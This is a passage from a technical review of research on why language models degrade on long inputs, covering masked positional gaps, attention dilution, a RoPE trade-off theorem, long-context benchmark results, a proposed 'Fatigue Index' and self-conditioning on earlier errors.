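The check shows that the model can access the evidence, but not that it uses all of it when it answers, because the copying prompt tells the model to go through the text token by token, while the ordinary MMLU prompt asks only for the number of the correct option. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, restarting with the recited evidence raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5 to 66.7, but a restart can't show which part of the long prompt lowered the score.

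Du and colleagues also tested three closed models, using only spaces as filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points on any task at 30,000 spaces, and Gemini gained 6 on GSM8K. The results for Claude (3.7 Sonnet in the paper's text, 3.5 in its table) are hard to use. Its VarSum and HumanEval rows are identical, with a score of 90.2 without filler and then losses of 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8. The VarSum row is probably a copying error, because the figures fit a test of 164 problems, the size of HumanEval, and every other VarSum score is a whole percentage. On MMLU, Claude fell from 82.2 to 14.6. Guessing among four options would score 25, which suggests that many answers were refusals or in the wrong form.

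### A loss with nothing extra to read

The masked condition bears most directly on fatigue. With 30,000 masked positions between the evidence and the question, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 50 on HumanEval. The mask increased the distance between the evidence and the question without giving the model any more readable text than the short prompt had, although Du and colleagues conclude that the sheer length of the input hurts performance. Attention dilution can't explain the loss, since masked tokens receive no attention.

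Du and colleagues relate the loss to the shortage of long distances in training, which An and colleagues proposed as the explanation for failures within the training length. This may be part of the cause, but Llama had already lost 11.3 points on MMLU at 3,750 masked positions, more than half of its loss at 30,000. A distance of 3,750 is hardly rare for a model with a training length of 128,000.

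To rule out any strain from tokens the model couldn't attend to, Liu deleted the filler and advanced the position numbers of whatever came after it. If the MMLU problem ends at position 99, the options might begin at position 30,100, with no tokens in between. On the Llama model in this test, deleting the filler gave the same results as explicitly masking it.

Liu ran this version on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, inserting gaps of 3,750 to 30,000 positions. At 30,000, the models lost between 11 and 18 points. The loss on Llama 3.2 levelled off beyond 15,000. Neither model had any filler to process, so accumulated strain can't have caused these losses.

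### The same distance filled with ordinary text

Liu used a simple retrieval task to test whether distance also causes ordinary long-input failures. Each context contained one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth and ended by asking for the code. Liu compared contexts of equal length, with the statement in the same place, and varied only the filler around it. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was more statements in the same form, such as codes for other nouns. In the masked condition, Liu hid the filler without changing the positions.

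The measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct code. If that probability is *p*₀ with no filler and *p* with filler, the loss in nats is

*Δ* = ln(*p*₀ / *p*)

so a loss of *Δ* multiplies the probability by *e*^(−*Δ*). The table gives the median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens. The last column shows what would become of a probability of 0.90.

| Filler | Median loss in nats | Probability multiplied by | 0.90 becomes |
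|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral numbers, visible | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.896 |
| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Competing statements, visible | 4.76 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

Across the three kinds of neutral filler, accuracy at 32,000 tokens was 96 to 99 percent when the filler was visible and 48 to 54 percent when it was masked. The distance was the same in both conditions, so the drop must be due at least partly to something about the empty gap.

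The visible condition also counts against strain from token count. The model processed 32,000 tokens, stored keys and values for all of them, and then answered about as well as it did on the short prompt. If every processed token left a little strain behind, it should have appeared here. A defender could reply that looking up one number is too easy to reveal the strain, or that random numbers strain a model less than an argument or a program does, but either way they would be giving up the idea that token count is what matters.

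The evidence for this result is limited. It comes from one artificial task, and only Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested up to 32,000 tokens with visible neutral filler. Three other models, of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was an exception, losing 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens, a drop of about 43% in probability. The damage from masking also varies, and was 0.1 to 0.4 nats on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

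There is some evidence from larger models on reasoning tasks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put GSM8K problems either in the middle or at the end of unrelated Wikipedia and news text. They moved each problem as a whole, so evidence and question stayed together. For three of five models, moving the problem from the end to the middle changed scores by no more than 4 points at any length up to 64,000 tokens. A fourth, GLM-4.7-FlashX, lost 14 points at 64,000, which could be chance with only 50 problems per condition. Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points at 8,000 tokens, 29 at 32,000 and 30 at 64,000. So ordinary text can harm some models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which is one of the two models in Liu's MMLU test.

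### Rival statements and the attention left on the evidence

The largest losses Liu measured came from competing statements, mostly from those that gave the same noun a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models lost 0.02 to 0.34 nats on average when there were no such statements and 1.38 to 3.24 when there was at least one. Even at a fixed length, the loss rose with the number of these statements. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, it averaged 0.03 nats with none, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. Statements about other nouns made almost no difference, although Liu could measure their effect separately only in these short contexts.

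However, a context that gives the river two codes has no single right answer, which makes the headline figure less impressive than it looks. At 32,768 tokens, an average of about 50 statements contradicted the one that Liu counted as correct. A reader who found every statement and picked a code at random would choose the "right" one about 2 percent of the time, a loss of roughly 3.9 nats. The model's loss was 4.76 nats, so most of it reflects a question that no reader could answer reliably. But when only one statement contradicted the correct one, the model did worse than choosing between the two codes at random, which would give a loss of only 0.69 nats.

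Competing text can also lower accuracy when the problem has a definite answer. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' experiments, MiMo-v2-Flash solved GSM8K problems in the middle of 64,000 tokens of neutral text about as well as at the end. When the filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, it scored 96 percent with the problem at the end and 8 percent with it in the middle. Across the first five models, 76 percent of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent at the end. The failure may partly come from ambiguity about which problem to solve, since adding a second copy of the problem at the end restored MiMo's score. Length and position were the same with both kinds of filler, so neither can explain why accuracy in the middle was near-perfect with neutral text but 8 percent with mathematics problems.

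Newer models do better when the filler is worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, three of four newer models scored within 6 points of their end-position accuracy. With unanswered problems as filler, all four still lost between 16 and 56 points across the lengths tested.

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence still received. In each model, Liu chose the eight attention heads that attended most to the evidence in the short prompt, then recorded *a*, the share of their attention that went from the last token of the question to the evidence. Across 126,473 trials of up to 2,048 tokens, ln(1/*a*) explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2 to 8 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the figures were 32 and 2 percent.

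Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and then accuracy dropped steeply. A model's attention to the evidence could therefore decline gradually as text accumulates, and the model could still appear to fail suddenly.

This comparison is somewhat biased against length, because each analysis covered only a fourfold range of lengths, while the number of rivals varied widely between contexts. In contexts without rivals, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation. Liu also didn't intervene on attention, so the measurements show that it predicts failure but not that it causes it. They are consistent with a failure that depends on which tokens compete for attention when the model answers, which wouldn't require a lasting effect of earlier work.

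### How far an empty gap resembles a long input

Because training text has no gaps in its numbering, an empty gap is unfamiliar in a way that a real 30,000-token input is not. In Liu's masked retrieval task, the evidence is cut off on both sides and has nothing nearby to attend to except itself. The drop in performance under masking shows that position signals alone can do damage, but it doesn't show that they cause the damage on real inputs, where the positions in between are occupied.

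MMLU would be the benchmark to settle this on, because Du and colleagues' result holds up there. Liu made one comparison on it, using Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens. The model scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 with visible neutral text and 53.9 with the text masked. The order is the same as in retrieval, but the differences are small. Liu's confidence intervals for 1,000 questions extend about 3 points either way, so the visible text may have done no harm. Liu didn't test visible text on MMLU at longer lengths, so the results don't show how much of the 11 to 18 points lost at 30,000 positions comes from the gap itself and how much from the distance.

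Distance may matter more for reasoning than for retrieval. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* shows that a change in distance alone can reverse which of two tokens a query attends to more, and finds this weakness mainly in reasoning tasks. This weakness would affect a real long input as well as an empty gap.

A gap is also abnormal only for a model that hasn't trained on gaps. With PoSE, training on such jumps prepared a model for real long inputs. Zhu and colleagues used only one jump per text because they expected more jumps to move the text further from what the model had trained on. Repeating the masked MMLU test on a model trained this way would help show whether the performance loss comes from the gap's unfamiliarity, in which case it should disappear, or from some deeper difficulty with distance.

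Other experiments suggest that models tolerate some gaps well. In *EpiKV*, Kolawole and Smith (2026) delete most of a model's stored keys and values while it works through a mathematics problem, and leave the rest at their original positions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.3 percent when it kept about 1,000 tokens, compared with 69.9 percent when it kept everything. Its solutions were usually several thousand tokens long, so there were many gaps between the tokens it kept. But the model had computed those tokens while the deleted ones were still visible, so their keys and values could carry some of the missing information. The method also always keeps the prompt and the latest 128 tokens. An isolated piece of evidence in Liu's task has neither of these advantages.

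Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, stopped the last token of a prompt from attending to a set of worked examples while keeping the positions unchanged. Llama 3.3 70B then classified 59.3 percent of news items correctly, compared with 58.3 percent when the prompt had no examples, a difference of two answers out of 204. This provides little evidence about gaps of 30,000 positions, because the experiment used one compressed model and a fairly short gap, and the tokens of the news item could still attend to the examples.

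### Spaces, and evidence beside the question

The distance between evidence and question can't explain all of Du and colleagues' results. When they put the spaces first and kept the evidence beside the question, Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, both on VarSum. That distance stayed the same, so the result favours strain or dilution over unfamiliar distances.

The spaces themselves are the more likely cause. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liu found that 4,096 tokens of visible whitespace lowered the MMLU score from 59.1 to 36.0, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it by less than 2 points. At 2,048 tokens, whitespace did not cause a similar drop. Du and colleagues chose spaces as the filler they expected to be least distracting, but a long run of one token is very unlike ordinary text.

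Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe a possible mechanism in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. Many models give a large share of attention to the first token of a sequence, which absorbs attention not needed elsewhere. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks that token, and a neuron in a later layer then makes the token's vector unusually large, which draws attention to it. When one word repeats many times, the first layer doesn't distinguish the repeats from a first token, so it marks them too and they all attract abnormal attention. Yona and colleagues saw similar patterns in Llama 3 and Mistral, the model families that Du and colleagues tested.

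If spaces behave the same way, 30,000 of them could pull attention away from the evidence wherever it appears. In the spaces-first arrangement, the evidence can also attend to the spaces before it, so its stored keys and values may differ from those in the short prompt. Yona and colleagues studied repeated words and didn't test spaces on these tasks, so this explanation remains a guess. Repetition alone isn't enough to cause harm, since one of Liu's harmless fillers was a single repeated sentence.

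Text does less harm than spaces when it comes before an intact problem, at least in mathematics. Zhang, Huang and colleagues put GSM8K problems after 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions. The first five models they tested scored 90 to 98 percent, none more than 6 points below its score without filler. The worked solutions may have helped by serving as examples, though, and GSM8K was also the task on which Du and colleagues' models lost least in this arrangement. Three models lost 28 to 46 points on multiple-choice science questions placed at the end, after 8,000 tokens of unanswered mathematics problems. The researchers think the models confused the two answer formats.

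Llama's MMLU results are the hardest to explain. At 30,000 tokens, it lost 20.2 points with spaces between the evidence and the question, 21.1 with masked filler, and 19.4 with the evidence beside the question. At 15,000 tokens, all three losses were between 15.3 and 15.6 points. Strain can't be the shared cause, because a similar positional gap lowers scores even when there is no filler to process. Distance to the evidence can't be the shared cause either, because it didn't grow when the evidence was beside the question. In all three arrangements, the question is far from the first token of the prompt, which usually receives the attention that models don't need elsewhere. But ordinary text moves the question just as far from that token, and it did little harm to Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens. The similar losses may have different causes. Running the same MMLU questions with 30,000 tokens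 of ordinary text, once between the evidence and the question and once before both, would show whether Llama loses those 20 points on a normal long input.

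## Losses that training on long inputs may not remove

Because of the way attention works, a model might lose accuracy on long inputs even if it had trained on plenty of them and had no fatigue. This limit would apply from the start of every run and disappear as soon as the extra tokens were removed. More training could raise the limit but not remove it. Attention dilution is the best-known candidate, and RoPE may impose a separate limit.

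### How far one token must lead

Suppose the token that holds the evidence scores *d* points above *n* other tokens, all of which tie. Its share of the attention is

*a* = exp(*d*) / (exp(*d*) + *n*)

The evidence receives half the attention when exp(*d*) equals *n*, which requires a lead of *d* = ln *n*.

| Competing tokens | Lead needed for half the attention | Share with a lead of 10 | Share with a lead of 12 |
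|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 96% | 99% |
| 8,000 | 9.0 | 73% | 95% |
| 128,000 | 11.8 | 15% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2% | 14% |

The necessary lead grows slowly, by only 2.1 points between 128,000 competitors and a million. But if the lead stays the same, each doubling of the input roughly halves the evidence's share once the competitors far outnumber exp(*d*).

Han and colleagues' proof of dilution assumes that attention scores stay within fixed bounds. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that this assumption holds in an ordinary transformer. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set. Attention then produces weighted averages, which can't be more extreme than the values that go into them, and the other operations in a layer are continuous. The vectors therefore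 stay within a limited region at every layer, and so do the scores. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by *δ*, softmax, the formula that turns scores into shares of attention, can't give any of *n* tokens a share larger than exp(*δ*)/*n*.

The bound holds with RoPE but not with ALiBi, whose distance penalty grows without limit.

The proof shows that attention must eventually become diluted as inputs grow, but not at what length. To measure the spread of scores in practice, Veličković and colleagues ran Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7. A head with that spread can put no more than about 7 percent of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens. But the widest spread in the same model was 14.8, enough in principle to keep half the attention on one token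 among 2.6 million. A few heads with that spread might be enough for a model to find a fact, provided they score the right token highest.

Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its features. Accuracy was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 89.7 with 128, 53.8 with 1,024 and 12.4 with 16,384. The items have no order, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the decline. Strain can't explain it either, because the network processes each item separately before the attention step, and extra items can't damage the largest item's vector.

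Sharpening the attention at test time raised accuracy with 1,024 items only slightly, from 53.8 to 57.7 percent. The researchers point out that the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and sharpening then concentrates attention on that item. So dilution in the strict sense probably accounts for only part of the loss. In real text, too, competing items don't all score the same, and the more of them there are, the more likely one is to outscore the evidence. The largest losses Liu found, for instance, came from rival statements rather than the amount of text.

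### Dilution as a failure to generalize

Training on short sequences may teach a model to give relevant tokens only as large a lead in attention score as short sequences require. If so, dilution on a longer input results from its unfamiliar length, and training on longer sequences could correct it.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied a very simple task, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one. In their simplified analysis, every symbol influences the answer, but the first has a higher score and so counts for more. If its score exceeds the others' by more than the natural logarithm of the string's length, the first symbol always decides the answer. Otherwise the remaining symbols can outweigh it. A lead of 2.4 is enough for strings of 10 symbols, while strings of 1,000 need more than 6.9. When they trained small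 transformers on strings of 10 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing. Even training on strings of 300 left some errors.

Their remedy is to multiply every attention score by the logarithm of the input length. With a multiplier of *s* ln *n*, where *s* is a constant, the evidence's share becomes

*a* = 1 / (1 + *n*^(1 − *sd*))

A symbol with a lead of 1/*s* now receives half the attention at any length, and with a larger lead its share rises as the input grows. With this change, the transformers solved the task perfectly on strings of 1,000 symbols, whatever length they had trained on.

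Chiang and Cholak also tried the multiplier on English-to-Vietnamese translation, scored out of 100 for overlap with human translations. When they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the multiplier raised the score from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same mix of lengths, the scores were 32.6 without it and 32.5 with it. Evidently the ordinary model had already learned large enough leads for the lengths it trained on, leaving little dilution to correct. This result may not hold for inputs thousands of times longer than these sentences.

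Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, tested the idea on a 162-million-parameter language model. Before settling on a formula, Nakanishi let a model learn a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithm of the context size, which suggests that ordinary training benefits from this kind of scaling too.

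For the main test, Nakanishi trained models at 1,024 tokens, raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 500,000 without further training, and hid a seven-digit number in longer texts. The model with length-scaled attention retrieved the number fairly reliably at about 10 times its training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts. In a sample text of 8,000 tokens, even the ordinary model's head that attended most to the number gave it almost no weight. The comparison somewhat favors length-scaled attention, because the change of base made the ordinary model worse even on short texts. Some of the advantage may therefore come from handling altered positions better.

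Nakanishi switched some models to length-scaled attention late in pretraining or after it. These models retrieved better than the ordinary model but far worse than the one that had used length-scaled attention throughout. Queries and keys apparently have to develop together with the scaling, so adding it to an existing model is only a partial fix. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related design and calls the logarithm of the length crucial to it, though hardware limits restricted the evaluation to a sequence length of 1,024.

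The proof that attention must spread out assumes that attention scores are multiplied by a fixed number, so it doesn't cover attention whose multiplier grows with input length. But when another token scores higher than the evidence, a larger multiplier only increases that token's advantage.

Training length is also a poor guide to whether dilution is unfamiliar to a model. Veličković and colleagues note that what matters for an attention head is the largest problem it encountered in training, which can be much smaller than the longest context. A model might train on 128,000-token documents but rarely have to choose among more than a few dozen similar passages. It could then fail on a 50,000-token prompt containing a thousand near-identical invoices. Training on more long documents would help only if they contained more similar passages to choose among.

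Training can also produce a larger lead than it required, as the PoSE models' success on texts far longer than their training texts suggests. Dilution is a built-in limit only if the lead is still too small after the model has trained with as many competitors as it faces in use. None of these experiments tests this at the lengths of today's largest context windows.

### A conflict within RoPE

In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (September 2026) prove that RoPE has a different kind of limit. Suppose that, for a query related to "country", the key "France" scores higher than the key "chair" at distance zero. For attention to work over a long context, "France" should keep its lead when both keys are equally far back. The scores should also change noticeably when a key moves by one position, so that attention can distinguish neighbouring positions. The theorem applies both requirements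 to one key's lead over the other.

The two requirements conflict. RoPE's fast-rotating pairs of dimensions are needed to separate neighbouring positions, but over a long window their contributions fluctuate around zero almost like random noise, and a large fluctuation can reverse the lead. Slow-rotating pairs keep the lead steady but barely change between neighbouring positions.

Lengthening the window makes the conflict worse. In this analysis, a pair counts as slow only if its total rotation over the window stays below a threshold. In a longer window, a slow pair must rotate less per token, so it contributes less to the difference between neighbours. More of that difference must then come from the fast pairs, and the lead reverses more often.

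A simplified calculation assumes that the swings follow a bell curve. The lead then reverses at about 2 percent of distances if its steady part is twice the standard deviation of the swings, 16 percent if the two are equal, and 31 percent if the steady part is half the standard deviation.

The theorem starts from two tolerances, one for how often the lead may reverse and one for how much it must change between neighbouring positions. Under its conditions, no window beyond a certain length can satisfy both. This holds for any query and keys that training produces, so longer training can't remove the conflict, although it can change which comparisons a head makes.

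The theorem covers only a single attention head in which RoPE rotates every dimension, and it assumes that the query and keys stay fixed as the window grows. It also applies only to chosen "calibrated" windows, lengths at which a bell curve predicts the frequency of reversals to within a stated error. In a whole model, one head can specialise in content while another tracks position, and later layers can correct or combine their outputs. The theorem therefore gives no length at which a real model must fail, and it doesn't guarantee success at shorter lengths.

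Wu, Du and Peng also found that existing models can do better without further training. In 49 task settings, they used each model's queries and keys to estimate whether reversed leads or blurred positions were the greater weakness, relative to the other tasks. Where reversal seemed the bigger risk, they weakened the fast pairs in selected heads or stopped those pairs from rotating. Otherwise, they strengthened the fast pairs. The largest gains were 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

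Those figures come from an exploratory search. For each setting, the researchers tried several adjustments and reported the one that scored highest on the same examples, so chance probably inflates the gains. Even so, only 31 of the 49 settings improved on Qwen and 32 on Llama. But if a good part of the larger gains is real, these models had been losing accuracy that no theorem made unavoidable.

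### What models lose between 128,000 and a million tokens

In *ATLAS*, published in May 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 tokens up to a million where the task allowed. Their benchmark has three controlled tasks (retrieving items, combining scattered facts and tracing links in a graph) and four closer to real use (answering questions, learning from examples, understanding code and remembering conversations). The steadiest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, lost 5 to 15 points out of 100 as inputs grew from 128,000 to a million tokens.

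The table gives average scores over all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then over all lengths up to a million. Both averages give more weight to longer lengths.

| Model | Controlled tasks | Realistic tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 → 77.2 | 72.9 → 64.0 | 77.1 → 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.4 → 66.3 | 75.0 → 66.4 | 77.8 → 68.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 → 78.6 | 65.7 → 56.3 | 74.6 → 67.8 |
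| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 76.9 → 61.5 | 71.7 → 60.5 | 72.0 → 63.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 → 58.7 | 64.3 → 48.2 | 73.7 → 58.2 |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 43.4 → 16.9 | 45.8 → 9.9 | 39.9 → 15.8 |

The overall score makes models look steadier than they are, because a third of it comes from tests on documents at their original lengths, and that third is the same in both averages.

Some of the steepest drops may be due to truncation. When an input exceeded a model's context window, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle, so the model may never have received the evidence. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, which could be due to missing text as much as to any difficulty using the text that remained.

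Truncation may also explain why only some abilities decline. GPT-5.2's average for learning from examples was still 98 with inputs of up to a million tokens, but its retrieval average fell from 88 to 47 and its question-answering average from 75 to 31. A general loss of capacity from processing many tokens should have affected all three. Cutting out the middle of the input would produce roughly this pattern, because a model can't retrieve a passage that has been removed but can still learn from examples after losing many of them.

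Several tasks, including the graph task based on Graphwalks, also get harder as they get longer. For question answering, the researchers made several of the shorter versions by removing passages from the million-token version, so the longer versions contain more competing passages. A model that handled length perfectly might still lose points on the longer versions of both tasks.

### Why the remaining loss doesn't reveal its cause

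Suppose a model accepts the whole input but scores 10 points lower at a million tokens than at 128,000. If its developer trained it on very few sequences that long, or on many in which the last page hardly depended on the first, unfamiliarity could explain the loss, and better training data might remove it. If the developer had used plenty of suitable million-token text, the loss would more likely come from dilution, the conflict within RoPE, harder tasks or strain.

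Outsiders can't tell these cases apart when a developer keeps its training data secret. Published weights help somewhat, because researchers can measure how far the evidence leads its competitors, mask the filler, or change the position numbers. But researchers still can't count how often a given distance appeared in training, as An and colleagues did for their own models.

Comparing models doesn't supply the missing evidence. Of the 15 models that Huang and colleagues ran with extended reasoning, 11 lost less than a quarter of their overall score when the average included lengths up to a million tokens. Models run without it lost 20 to 60 percent. Reasoning might help a model recover evidence it missed at first, but these models also differ in training data and methods. Huang and colleagues decline to name a cause without controlled experiments.

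An experiment could train several copies of a model on increasing amounts of million-token text, then test them on a task where the number of rival passages stays fixed as the input grows. If the performance loss on longer inputs kept shrinking with more training, unfamiliarity would be the natural explanation. If the loss levelled off above zero, the researchers could repeat the training with length-scaled attention from the start. An improvement would point to dilution. If there were none, strain and the limits of RoPE would be the main remaining explanations.

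## Degradation that builds up during a run

Accumulated strain is most likely to appear in long answers. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistake or a repeated phrase can affect everything that follows. The best evidence for a fatigue-like explanation comes from long answers and from models that carry a running summary of everything they have read.

### The Fatigue Index

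To track cognitive fatigue, Marwah and colleagues combine three signals that they measure as the model writes. Prompt attention is the share of attention that the newest token gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, averaged over the heads in the last layer. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, and is low when the model is almost sure of one token. Drift is the distance between the last layer's current vector and its vector at the end of the prompt. The Fatigue Index is a weighted sum:

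*F* = 0.40 (1 − *A*) + 0.35 *E* + 0.25 *D*

*A* is the prompt attention. *E* is a penalty for unusual entropy, which is zero inside a "healthy" band from 3.8 to 5.0 and rises to at most 1 outside it. *D* is the drift divided by a fixed cap, and is also at most 1. Marwah and colleagues chose the weights in advance and gave prompt attention the largest because they consider it the most important for following instructions.

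If prompt attention falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the first term rises from 0.20 to 0.36, which adds 0.16 to the index whatever the quality of the output. Ordinary attention dilution could cause a similar fall in a healthy model. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 64-token prompt and its own output, the prompt's share would be 50 percent after 64 tokens of output and 35 percent after 120.

In the main experiments, OPT-2.7B, a small model that Meta released in 2022, answered 27,405 questions from three standard datasets, writing up to 120 tokens per answer. The index followed almost the same course on all three datasets. It jumped within the first five tokens, then rose more slowly towards about 0.94.

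Five tokens is very little work, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the jump. Part of the jump follows from the definition of drift, which is zero at the end of the prompt and grows as soon as the model processes a different token. The slow rise afterwards is more likely to reflect something that accumulates, although dilution would also produce it.

### What the index predicts

The index predicts repetition well. Marwah and colleagues counted how much of each answer repeated earlier phrases and labelled the most repetitive quarter as severely degraded. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen severely degraded answer scores higher on the index than a randomly chosen answer from the rest. An uninformative index would have an AUROC of 0.5.

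| Score, on HotpotQA | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Entropy alone | 0.954 |
| Drift alone | 0.929 |
| Prompt attention alone | 0.307 |

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.95, but the main text gives 0.978. The text also lists drift as the best single signal, at 0.951, but the table lists entropy. The abstract gives a rank correlation of 0.94 between the index and repetition, but the table gives 0.82 to 0.86. The index detects repetition on any of these numbers, so the discrepancies matter mainly for quoting the exact strength of the link.

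The result for prompt attention matters more because this signal has the largest weight in the index. The table's label suggests that the researchers inverted the signal, so that lower attention counts as more fatigue. If so, an AUROC of 0.307 means that repetitive answers tended to come with more attention to the prompt, so the signal predicts repetition in the wrong direction. Marwah and colleagues reply that they included it to track whether the model follows instructions, but they didn't test the index against instruction-following.

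Entropy alone does nearly as well as the full index, but it isn't independent of the outcome, because a model that repeats itself can predict its next token easily, which lowers its entropy. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. When they calculate the index from the first 20 tokens, the correlation is only about 0.4, which they take as a sign that degradation is cumulative. The overlap may also explain the weak early correlation, since a signal that partly measures repetition would correlate better once the repetition had begun.

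The healthy band for entropy is also a problem. Marwah and colleagues report mean entropies for nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and all are below the band's lower limit of 3.8. The lowest, 0.31, belongs to Llama-2-13B-Chat, which kept giving grammatical stock refusals, a behaviour the paper calls "safety fatigue". A model that has learned to refuse in a fixed form will always have low entropy, however little it has written.

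Unfamiliar positions are unlikely to have caused any of this, because the experiments allowed at most 2,048 tokens. To test context length, the researchers added neutral filler to produce contexts of 192 to 1,446 tokens. Drift and entropy varied more in longer contexts. At 1,446 tokens, prompt attention was close to zero throughout, which the paper describes as early collapse. But the index covers only 64 tokens of the prompt, which would receive 33 percent of evenly spread attention in a context of 192 tokens and 4 percent in one of 1,446. Prompt attention was also already near zero at the first generated token, so it can't have declined during the run.

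### Resetting the context

A test of recovery would help show whether the index measures strain. The paper reports no such test, but some of its authors built a demonstration that is close to one. In *Chatsparent*, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) display the index while a model writes and let the user intervene. One intervention rebuilds the context every 50 tokens from the original prompt and the latest 128 tokens. Another rebuilds it when attention to the prompt falls below a threshold.

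On a single question with Falcon-7B-Instruct, the mean index was 0.36 without intervention, 0.34 with regular resets and 0.32 with the triggered reset. The researchers don't report whether the answer improved. The resets couldn't have removed the effects of earlier writing, because the answer was limited to 120 tokens and a reset keeps the latest 128. After a reset, the model still had its whole answer in its context, plus a fresh copy of the prompt.

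A third intervention adjusted the randomness of the model's choices to keep entropy near 2.8, which lowered the index to 0.31. This drop was expected because entropy is part of the index. The demonstration also moves the healthy entropy band to 1.5–3.0. Under the original band, an entropy of 2.8 would add 0.09 to the index, so the same behaviour would count as mildly fatigued instead of ideal.

In their summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, Marwah and colleagues say they borrowed the term "fatigue" as an analogy. They state in the paper that they make no claim about cognition or experience, and they describe their index as correlational. It shows that some measurable quantities change together as a small model writes and begins to loop, but it doesn't identify the cause.

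### Errors that lead to more errors

One possible cause is the text the model has already written. A model that has written the same phrase twice may be more likely to write it a third time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes similarly make further mistakes more likely.

The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and −18 after "chair".

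Long tasks of this kind can fail without any decline in the model. If each step succeeds with a fixed probability *p*, and one error spoils the task, the chance of finishing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. The length at which this chance falls to one half is

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If a model must get every step right and has the same independent probability *p* of doing so at each one, its chance of finishing a task falls to half at 69 steps when *p* is 0.99, and at 693 steps when *p* is 0.999. A model that completes most 20-step tasks and few 200-step tasks may therefore be just as reliable on the last step as on the first.

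Sinha and colleagues separated this from real decline by scoring each turn on its own. If the model wrongly gives −17 after "chair" and the next word adds 5, then −12 counts as a correct update. Accuracy still fell over successive turns in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, though most were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run.

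To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. They kept the format and the number of turns the same, varied the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than on their first turn, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

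Neither unfamiliar length nor strain from the amount of processing can explain the second effect, because the histories were equally long. The difference between the two effects was clearest in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history, but errors in the history still made them worse.

In an ordinary run, the model itself produces the errors in its context, so self-conditioning fits a broad fatigue-like reading quite well. In this experiment, however, the researchers wrote the errors that lowered the model's accuracy. The cause of the drop is therefore in the text, and a fresh model given the same text will be less accurate immediately.

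Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training to predict likely text. A record full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a model trained this way will tend to produce one. On that account, the model fails because it recognises the pattern, which is almost the opposite of failing because the input is unfamiliar.

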